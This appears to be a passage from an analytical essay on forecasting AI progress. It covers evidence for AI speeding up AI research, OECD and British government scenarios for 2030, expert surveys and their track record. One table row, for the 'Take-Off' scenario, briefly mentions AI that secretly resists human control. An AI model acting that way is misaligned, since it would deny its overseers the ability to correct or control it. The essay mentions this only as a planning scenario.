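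They used several methods, mainly to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
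| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now expect such a system in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

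The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 if the 80% share still applied. That is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, which Mowshowitz gives as 1.15 to 1.3. When a model assigns a probability below 4% to a reading this uncertain, there is some reason to doubt the reading as well as the model.

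The first method holds up better because it assumes no feedback, only that the present pace lasts. Even if the pace faded as in the earlier table, the method's dates would slip by only about three months. So a forecaster can doubt that the loop sustains itself and still expect very capable AI researchers soon.

### A gain that OpenAI had already had?

nostalgebraist, who found the separate bends in OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores, accepts that Anthropic's pace doubled but doubts the explanation. People credited OpenAI's bend to reasoning training, because coding agents were still too weak to help much, and Anthropic's to AI research. If each cause had doubled the pace of the whole field, the leading score would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, not twice as fast. On this account, Anthropic simply got large-scale reasoning training to work later than OpenAI did. METR's lower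 figure for all developers fits that well.

The timing counts slightly against this argument, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. For the argument to hold, the large-scale version of the training must have come at least half a year later, which is possible but hard for outsiders to confirm.

A related claim is that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus line. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Mowshowitz replies that a single jump fits the scores of the public models but not those of the unreleased ones, which continue along a steeper line.

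dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new line starts ten weeks later to give Mythos time to affect research. A jump therefore explains some of the doubling but leaves most of it. None of this refutes nostalgebraist, whose claim is about a lasting change of slope.

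Both explanations could be right at different times. METR credits AI with most of the current speed-up but not with starting it, and dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The researchers don't agree on the cause. Of the eleven METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

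### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current rate. Cotra accepts this, so they disagree mostly about whether AI's help will grow fast enough.

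A simple multiplier illustrates the gap between them. Suppose each step of progress lets AI contribute a further fraction s of a step, which contributes a further s², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − s) steps, and the loop sustains itself only when s reaches 1. If the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, s is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. The AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 implies an s of about 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but less than half of the required 1. However, s should rise as AI takes over more of the work, so its future value can't be inferred from its current one.

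Naam published the essay in late September, before METR's assessment, and denied in a heading that there are signs of acceleration. METR's findings have weakened that claim. His argument about diminishing returns is stronger, since nobody has shown that AI's help can keep growing as fast as the earlier table requires. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the question needs better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

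### Telling a one-time gain from a lasting loop

A one-time gain would look different from a lasting loop over the next year or two. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's scores are now rising by about 29 points a year. The decay formula above gives the first row's figures for a fading gain.

| Observation | One-time gain | Lasting feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI | Rises about 23 points in the next year and 18 in the year after | Rises 29 points or more each year |
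| OpenAI's ECI | Keeps the slope it has had since 2024 | Bends upwards a second time |
| Speed-up that staff get from AI | Levels off, perhaps near 12-fold | Keeps multiplying |
| Open-ended research tasks | Improve much less than tasks a computer can check | Start to catch up |
| Progress when compute growth slows | Slows with it | Slows less, or not at all |

A steady 29 points a year would not settle the matter, because OpenAI's scores have kept rising at a faster rate since 2024, and that speedup began without much help from AI. OpenAI's scores are therefore a better test of nostalgebraist's argument. Its researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should speed up again. If it doesn't, Anthropic's late start on reasoning training becomes the more likely explanation.

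The speed-up that staff report is also hard to interpret, because companies can raise it temporarily by spending more on AI. dprkay notes that among OpenAI's researchers, daily spending on AI at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable. Reinforcement learning may have a similar limit, because it already uses so much of the training compute that its share may be unable to double again.

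Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. Shrinking times would show that the loop is speeding up, and a floor on them would show roughly where the speeding up has to end. But no measurement over a limited period can show that growth will reach infinity by some date. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, for example, the level would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. The choice of measure can also mislead, since an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model does tasks like METR's with perfect reliability.

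The clearest test may come if spending on chips slows between 2027 and 2029, as SemiAnalysis now forecasts. Laboratories would then have to get more of their progress from better algorithms. If AI keeps improving at today's pace while compute grows much more slowly, AI that does AI research must be making up the difference.

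## How do official scenarios describe a slowdown?

Governments have to write budgets and laws before anyone knows whether compute growth will slow down, or whether AI that does AI research could make up for a slowdown. To help them, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, published scenarios in 2026. The OECD's are in the working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues already cited for figures on compute, and GO-Science's are in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Both bodies describe a slowdown in some detail, but neither includes a scenario of linear growth or estimates how likely its scenarios are.

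### How the OECD built its four futures

Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2026. As a working paper, it does not give the OECD's official view, but the OECD says it contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also used standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces behind a trend and scanning for early signs of change, and extrapolated trends in task length to quantify each scenario. The paper uses information available up to October 2025.

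The four classes of scenario for 2030 are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. In Progress Slows, deep learning matures and researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Bigger models and more reasoning training still help, but less than developers hoped, so investors provide less money and compute grows more slowly. By 2030, AI models are useful assistants that quickly finish well-defined tasks, but people still have to define those tasks and review important decisions. The models learn little during use, and robots are still mostly limited to laboratories and warehouses.

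Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each class. As a reason to expect a slowdown, they note that each generation of OpenAI's models has used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, which can't continue without enormous investment. As a reason to doubt one, they note that the five American companies with the highest capital spending were due to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026.

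Each class also has variants in which some abilities progress at a different pace from the rest. In one variant of the stall, for example, models become much better at mathematics and coding but at little else.

### The rule behind "Progress Slows"

An annex gives each of the four classes a rule for how the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate grows. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, the doubling time stays the same, at seven months for software. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

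The ratio of each doubling time to the one before, k, is 1.3 in Progress Slows, 1 in Progress Continues, 0.9 in Progress Accelerates and 2 for a straight line. No value of k describes the stall, because it has a ceiling. The table applies the rules to software tasks, starting from the paper's 137 minutes at the end of October 2025 and running for 56 months to mid-2030, with the straight line added for comparison.

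| Path | k | Rise by mid-2030 | Calculated task length | Length given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | none | 2-fold | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Straight line | 2 | 9-fold | 21 hours | not a scenario |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 25-fold | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 256-fold | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 40,000-fold | 91,000 hours | over a month |

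Progress Slows is therefore sub-exponential but much faster than linear. Task length grows by about four and a half hours in the first year and by about twenty in the last. Linear growth of about four hours a year would fall in the wide gap between the stall and the slowdown, where the OECD has no scenario, so a planner who prepares for all four classes still won't have considered it.

Hobbs and colleagues express task lengths in 24-hour days and calendar months. For science questions, the stall doubles a task length of 741 minutes to 24.7 hours, which they list as one day. Their month has 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends. But METR, whose data they use, measures tasks in working time. The "24 days" of Progress Continues are therefore about three and a half months of full-time work, and the "2 days" of Progress Slows are more than a working week. Reading them as eight-hour days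 underestimates both by a factor of three.

The historical example for Progress Slows suggests a much harsher slowdown than the scenario's rule does. Hobbs and colleagues compare the scenario to antibiotics, where a "golden era" of discovery ran from the 1940s to the 1960s and new discoveries then became rarer. If fewer antibiotics are discovered each year, the total grows more slowly than a straight line, whereas under the rule the yearly gain more than quadruples by 2030.

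The same 30% has different effects on different kinds of work because Hobbs and colleagues apply it to each one's doubling time. Task length in mathematics had been doubling every 2.9 months, so even with the slowdown it grows from two hours to 17 of the paper's long days by 2030. That is not far short of the 24 days that software reaches without a slowdown. Self-driving cars, whose drives had been doubling in length only every 20 months, reach ten hours. Website navigation goes from two and a half minutes to one hour. Most of these trends are based on less data than the one for software.

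### How much depends on the percentages

In Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, and AI reaches the abilities the scenario describes in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach the same abilities in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and by 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant.

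These dates are less reliable than they look. Hobbs and colleagues say that task length stops being a useful measure beyond one month, and the plain exponential reaches that limit in the second half of 2030. A date of 2037 therefore requires about eleven or twelve more doublings beyond the range where they consider the measure useful.

Progress Slows uses only one figure, 30%, for how much longer each doubling takes than the last. Under the same formula, models would reach 164-hour tasks by mid-2030 if the figure were 10%, and 36-hour tasks if it were 50%. This range is fairly narrow compared with the seven-year spread in the dates for acceleration, and all of it is above the straight line.

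The starting pace matters at least as much as these percentages. Hobbs and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, but METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. If a slowdown with the 30% rule began from that faster pace in December 2026, task length would still grow about 56-fold by mid-2030. That is close to the 71-fold growth over the same period in the paper's February scenario, Progress Continues, which keeps the seven-month trend.

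### The stall rule against events

The stall is the easiest rule to check because it sets a limit that models should not pass. However, the paper gives the starting value for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes in an annex table and 217 minutes in the text. METR gives 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so 217 is probably a misreading of "2:17". The scenario's figure of four hours also fits 137 minutes. The limit is then 4.6 hours, or 7.2 hours if 217 minutes were correct.

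One model had arguably passed the lower limit before the paper came out. In December 2025, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks as GPT-5 and measured a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The measurement was far too uncertain for a margin of a quarter of an hour above the limit to mean much.

The next reading was much higher. On 20 February 2026, seventeen days after the paper appeared, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The lower end of the corrected interval, 5.3 hours, falls between the 4.6-hour and 7.2-hour limits.

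That comparison is a little unfair to the stall scenario, because the larger task set METR adopted in January had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to roughly three and a half hours. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly gives three hours. Doubling METR's new value gives a fairer limit of about 7.1 hours, which happens to be close to the one from the misprint.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is above the 7.1-hour limit, but METR (2026) shows that it depends on the method. Using only tasks that METR has never made public lowers the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human working times lowers it to about 7 hours and 38 minutes, and doing both gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is below the limit. The researcher who ran these tests warns that the correction for human times is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 probably passed the limit, though a cautious reader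 in February could have waited for results from another model. METR has reported rapid growth since then, which leaves little doubt that the limit has been passed.

The February reading also came earlier than expected under Progress Continues. A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 and its value on the new tasks, would have brought models to 12 hours around August 2026.

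Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, and nothing in the 2026 data rules that out. But the stall they describe in detail, where the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, can no longer happen unless AI gets worse. Anyone still using the scenario should first raise the capability level at which progress stalls.

### Britain's five scenarios

GO-Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026, after working on them with the AI Security Institute and the British technology ministry. They update a set from 2023. For that first set, the team picked five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 team kept most of this framework but rewrote the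 evidence and the stories. They also made job losses a separate uncertainty, which brings the total to six:

- capability, or how good the best AI becomes
- distribution and model access, or how many companies and countries can build or use it
- security, which covers both loss of control and malicious use
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. The capability scores form three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and if it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

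| Scenario | AI progress | What else happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Cautious adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models nearly match the best, with wider use and more misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses, with profits flowing abroad |
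| Take-Off | Accelerates | An arms race, and AI that secretly resists human control |

A slowdown in AI would not necessarily mean a quiet decade for a government. GO-Science's two slowdown scenarios both have the lowest capability score, but Slow Burn is a fairly calm world with high security, while Open Frontier is a disruptive one where attackers generally outpace defenders. GO-Science also suggests that slower progress could help China overtake the United States, and that a later breakthrough might catch institutions off guard.

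GO-Science gives no formula for the slowdown, so its scenarios can't be placed in the family of paths. Its few numbers are also hard to reconcile. In both scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030, models complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. But GO-Science also cites a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of about seven months. On that trend, models would reach 384-hour tasks (more than two months of full-time work) by January 2029, before the slowdown had begun.

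Different reliability thresholds are the most likely way to reconcile them. Hobbs and colleagues expect horizons at 80% success to be five to ten times shorter than those at 50%, which would reduce 384 hours to one to two working weeks. If "complete" means success most of the time, "days" is about right. GO-Science also warns that its trajectories draw on many sources and don't simply extend METR's trend. Still, two departments could read the same sentence and plan for AI with horizons that differ by a factor of ten.

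None of the British scenarios describes a stall, because even the lowest capability score stands for AI that is "substantially more capable" than today's. GO-Science lists continued growth in AI capabilities as its first key finding. The experts may have good reasons to believe that, but the scenarios are not evidence for it, since the scoring rules out any other result.

### Planning without probabilities

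Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they think the evidence is too weak, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own forecasts. GO-Science treats likelihoods as out of scope. It distinguishes risk, where people can calculate the odds from data, from deep uncertainty, where they don't even know the full range of outcomes.

A more practical obstacle to assigning probabilities is that the scenarios would have to exclude one another and together cover every possibility. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of its scenarios or move from one to another, and Hobbs and colleagues say their classes don't cover everything. The British scenarios also assume that the government takes no new action, so that officials can test policies against them. Any probability assigned to them would therefore apply only if the government took no such action.

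Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. GO-Science recommends stress-testing, in which officials examine a policy under all five futures and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also add a sudden shock to see whether a plan still works. Officials can do all of this without agreeing on how likely a slowdown is, and they consider unlikely futures that they might dismiss if they saw a probability of 5%.

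Scenarios alone are not enough to decide whether to prepare for one future when doing so costs money that would be wasted in another. Suppose a ministry can spend £100 million now on retraining workers, and the programme saves £300 million if AI progress continues and nothing if it slows. The programme is worth the money if the chance of continued progress is above one third, but no number of scenarios can show whether it is.

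The ministry could use a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Paying for retraining wastes £100 million if progress slows, while not paying misses a net gain of £200 million if progress continues. The rule therefore favours retraining, but it would do so even if continued progress had only a 2% chance, which few finance ministers would accept.

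Readers may also assign odds to the scenarios without noticing. Someone who treats all scenarios as equally likely gets a 50% chance of a slowdown or stall from the OECD's four classes and 40% from Britain's five, but these percentages only reflect how many of the scenarios involve one. The British figure is especially meaningless as a forecast because the experts in 2023 voted for variety rather than likelihood.

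Britain's health department left some scenarios out when it adapted the GO-Science set for its own planning, keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It took highly capable AI as given, reasoning that the real question for health care is how Britain deploys and governs it. That makes sense for finding out where the health system would come under strain, but it left the exercise with no slowdown scenario. Because the scenarios had no probabilities, the department also had no figure for how large a risk it was leaving out.

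The OECD paper gives some indication of which scenarios are more likely. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had expectations for 2030 that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although some also found a stall or an acceleration plausible. This is not enough for the imaginary ministry to decide whether to pay for the retraining. It should pay if there is a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 70% chance of continued progress, but not if the odds are reversed.

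## What do experts expect, and how accurate have they been?

Officials can't get the odds of a slowdown from scenarios, but they can ask people who follow AI closely, a method researchers call expert elicitation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey of this kind, completed in February 2026, in which economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 39%. That figure is easy to misread because "slow" does not mean linear in the survey, and because most AI forecasters have recently expected too little progress.

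### The sample and the scenarios

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 of them, or 3%, completed the survey. After removing people who didn't fit their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy specialists. They added 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for other differences between experts who were willing to complete such a long survey and those who weren't.

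Respondents read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. For each scenario, respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge it the best match to reality.

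| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 38% | 62% including rapid | |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Forecasts vary much more within each group than between groups. Among AI experts, the middle half of the answers for slow progress runs from 16.5% to 60%, so their average of 38% combines very different views. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts from another group of experts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

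The forecast range also depends on how researchers combine such answers. For economic growth under rapid progress, Karger and colleagues took the median of the economists' low estimates and the median of their high ones, which gave a range of 1.2% to 5.5% a year for 2025–2029. Averaging the economists' full distributions instead raised the upper end to 6.4%, because that method preserves the disagreement among them.

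A forecast of ordinary economic growth doesn't imply that AI progress will slow. The same economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined chance of 61% and still expected growth of only 2.5% a year. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

### Where a straight line would fall

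The scenarios describe end points, not growth paths, but those for software can be roughly converted into time horizons. When the survey began, the leading 50% horizon was about 137 minutes. Completing half of all one-day jobs corresponds to a 50% horizon of eight hours, a 3.5-fold rise in just over five years. Completing "almost all" five-day jobs suggests an 80% horizon of at least 40 hours, and so a 50% horizon of 200 hours or more.

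Linear growth whose first doubling took seven months would reach about 22 hours by the end of 2030, compared with 70 hours under the OECD's rule for its Progress Slows scenario. A panel would therefore probably call linear growth "slow", but it would give the same label to a plateau and perhaps to a mild slowdown. The survey's 39% covers all of these outcomes.

By this translation, AI reached the software part of the slow scenario while the survey was still open, since METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, so the comparison somewhat overstates AI's abilities. The slow scenario in an earlier survey also included robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard objected that this was very optimistic, because forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot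 until 2032. A respondent could reasonably expect software to advance faster than the slow scenario and robots to advance more slowly, but had to give one set of probabilities covering both.

### A percentage of what?

*Introducing LEAP* presented the first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The paper reported these figures as the chance of each scenario, which the question had not asked for.

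titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why that is a different quantity. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which makes the average the best answer:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If answers were scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Someone who believes 23% should therefore give a different number under each rule, and neither number should be 23%. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread the question, so nobody knows exactly what the average of 23% measures.

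The institute corrected its wording. It had a decent reason for the format, because anyone can check in 2030 how a panel voted, whereas whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of opinion. Karger and colleagues used a version about the panel's overall judgement, which is closer to an ordinary probability. The rise from 28% to 38% for slow progress doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic, because both the question and the sample changed.

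### The straight line in the superforecasters' answers

Questions about quantities avoid these labels, and the answers to two of them together can show the shape of the path forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which panellists predicted the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last two columns of the table extend each group's expected gain for 2026, first exponentially and then linearly.

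| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Eight hours if exponential | Eight hours if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2027 | September 2028 |

For the rest of 2026, both groups expected a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the old exponential trend. Beyond that, the superforecasters' answers fit a straight line, and the experts' answers fall below one. Neither group was asked for a curve, and the two medians in a row may come from different people. Some panellists may also have allowed for METR running out of long tasks. These answers are still the closest thing to a forecast of linear AI progress in any of these surveys, though the forecasters may well not have realised they implied it.

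On 8 May, while the survey was open, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result accounted for most of the growth that the panellists had expected for the whole year.

### The Stanford panel on scaling

Every five years, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Its third report, by a panel of 12 chaired by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, appeared on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but now sees it held back by a shortage of good new data and by the cost of compute.

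The panel expects a change in what drives AI progress, with other methods, such as better algorithms, leading the next phase. Whether AI will also improve more slowly depends on how well those methods work. The forecast is hard to score because "too costly" has no threshold and companies may keep paying.

So far, the financial half of the argument looks stronger than the half about data. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February is evidence against the idea that a data shortage already limits pretraining, even if OpenAI was partly clearing a backlog. On finances, the panel also concluded that AI is "not yet paying its way", and within days SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI chips. The panel expected its report to be out of date by the time anyone read it.

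### Most forecasters expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The table lists some of these forecasts with others from the same period.

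| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
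| AI researchers in December 2024, first solution of a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | OpenAI published one in September 2026 |
| Pooled survey, score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |

Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey, which over a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences answered, was about thirty years too late. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who expects faster AI progress than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

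Todd traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected benchmark scores in a straight line while they were growing exponentially. Near the bottom of a benchmark, steady progress multiplies the score, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% is on course to go from 10% to 20% in a similar time, not to 12%.

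Cotra also set her January 2026 forecast between two trends, with a median estimate of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year. She gave a horizon above 40 hours only a 20% chance, but by March she had raised her central estimate past 100 hours because of a single new model. She now doubts that the measure will remain useful much longer, because a month-long project is easier to split into parts than an hour-long one, and a team of AI agents that can do 80-hour tasks might manage far bigger jobs.

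Todd's exercise makes forecasters look more timid than they were, for two reasons. First, he published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, but one that was too high can't be, so Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue, which he suspects was too high, is still open. Second, most of the misses have the same cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one mistake than to half a dozen separate ones.

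Forecasts that covered only 2025 were more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecasts in its earlier survey were about right on benchmarks, though too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on revenue. Forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### One scenario expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month up to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions by calculating the pace of progress on each one relative to the scenario. For example, if AI took twelve months to make the progress that the scenario expected in nine, the pace was 75%. The average across the quantitative predictions for 2025 was about 65%. By July 2026, with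 more data, they put the average at about 75%.

The average combines very uneven results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon grew as fast as in a typical run of the project's model from that time, but only 66% as fast as the curve in the published chart, which contained an error. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, raises the 2025 average from 65% to 75%, so the choice of method affects the average as much as half a year of new data.

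The update to 75% nevertheless suggests faster progress in 2026. If both averages are measured from publication, AI must have progressed at nearly 90% of the scenario's pace in the first half of the year. This inference is rough because the July figure is preliminary.

Progress can lag behind a forecast without slowing down. *AI 2027* describes superexponential growth, and progress at a constant 75% of its pace would still be superexponential. The grade shows that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected events too early, but it is little evidence of whether growth is becoming linear. Together with Todd's results, it places actual progress between what the typical expert expected and what one of the boldest scenarios predicted, and closer to the scenario in 2026.

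### Professional forecasters and productivity booms

All of these forecasts come from a period in which AI progress sped up. Forecasting a slowdown depends more on noticing a lasting change in trend, which economists have a longer record of trying to do. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* examines the ten-year forecasts of output per hour in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the survey whose answers resemble Philippon's additive model.

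| Forecast made in | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The forecasters missed the internet boom and then raised their forecast just as it was ending. The first miss is easy to excuse because the early data were far too low. In early 1997, official figures showed productivity growth of 0.8% for 1996, which years of revisions later raised to 2.7%. Anyone who relied on the published data would have forecast even slower growth than the professionals did. The second miss is harder to excuse because much better data were available by 2004. The forecasters seem to have assumed that recent growth would continue, a method that is accurate only while the trend holds.

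Data on AI arrive within weeks of a model's release, so forecasters should not need years to learn that the trend has changed. But the record of productivity forecasts suggests that surveys would show a slowdown only after it had started. A low probability of slow progress in such a survey is therefore weak evidence against a coming slowdown, and a sudden rise in that probability would mostly reflect changes already visible in the data.

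### Why more capable models can forecast a break worse

AI might forecast better than human experts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. In the latest Metaculus tournament, ten professionals beat the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found a weakness in AI forecasting that matters for questions such as whether AI progress is about to slow.

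Merrill and colleagues gave language models series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of a future value, from the 10th to the 90th. In one experiment, the numbers came from 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 steps of exponential growth and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, and in every epidemic a public-health measure later turned growth into decline. More capable models, as measured by ECI score, made worse forecasts (the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62). When the researchers replaced exponential growth with linear growth and kept the same kind of crash, more capable models forecast better (+0.61). Crashes alone therefore don't make more capable models forecast worse; the growth before the crash must also be accelerating.

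The errors come mainly from the 90th percentile. More capable models recognise the exponential and raise their high estimate to follow it, while their low estimate hardly moves. The score for a 90th percentile x, when the outcome is y, is a penalty of

0.9 × (y − x) if y is above x, and 0.1 × (x − y) if y is below x

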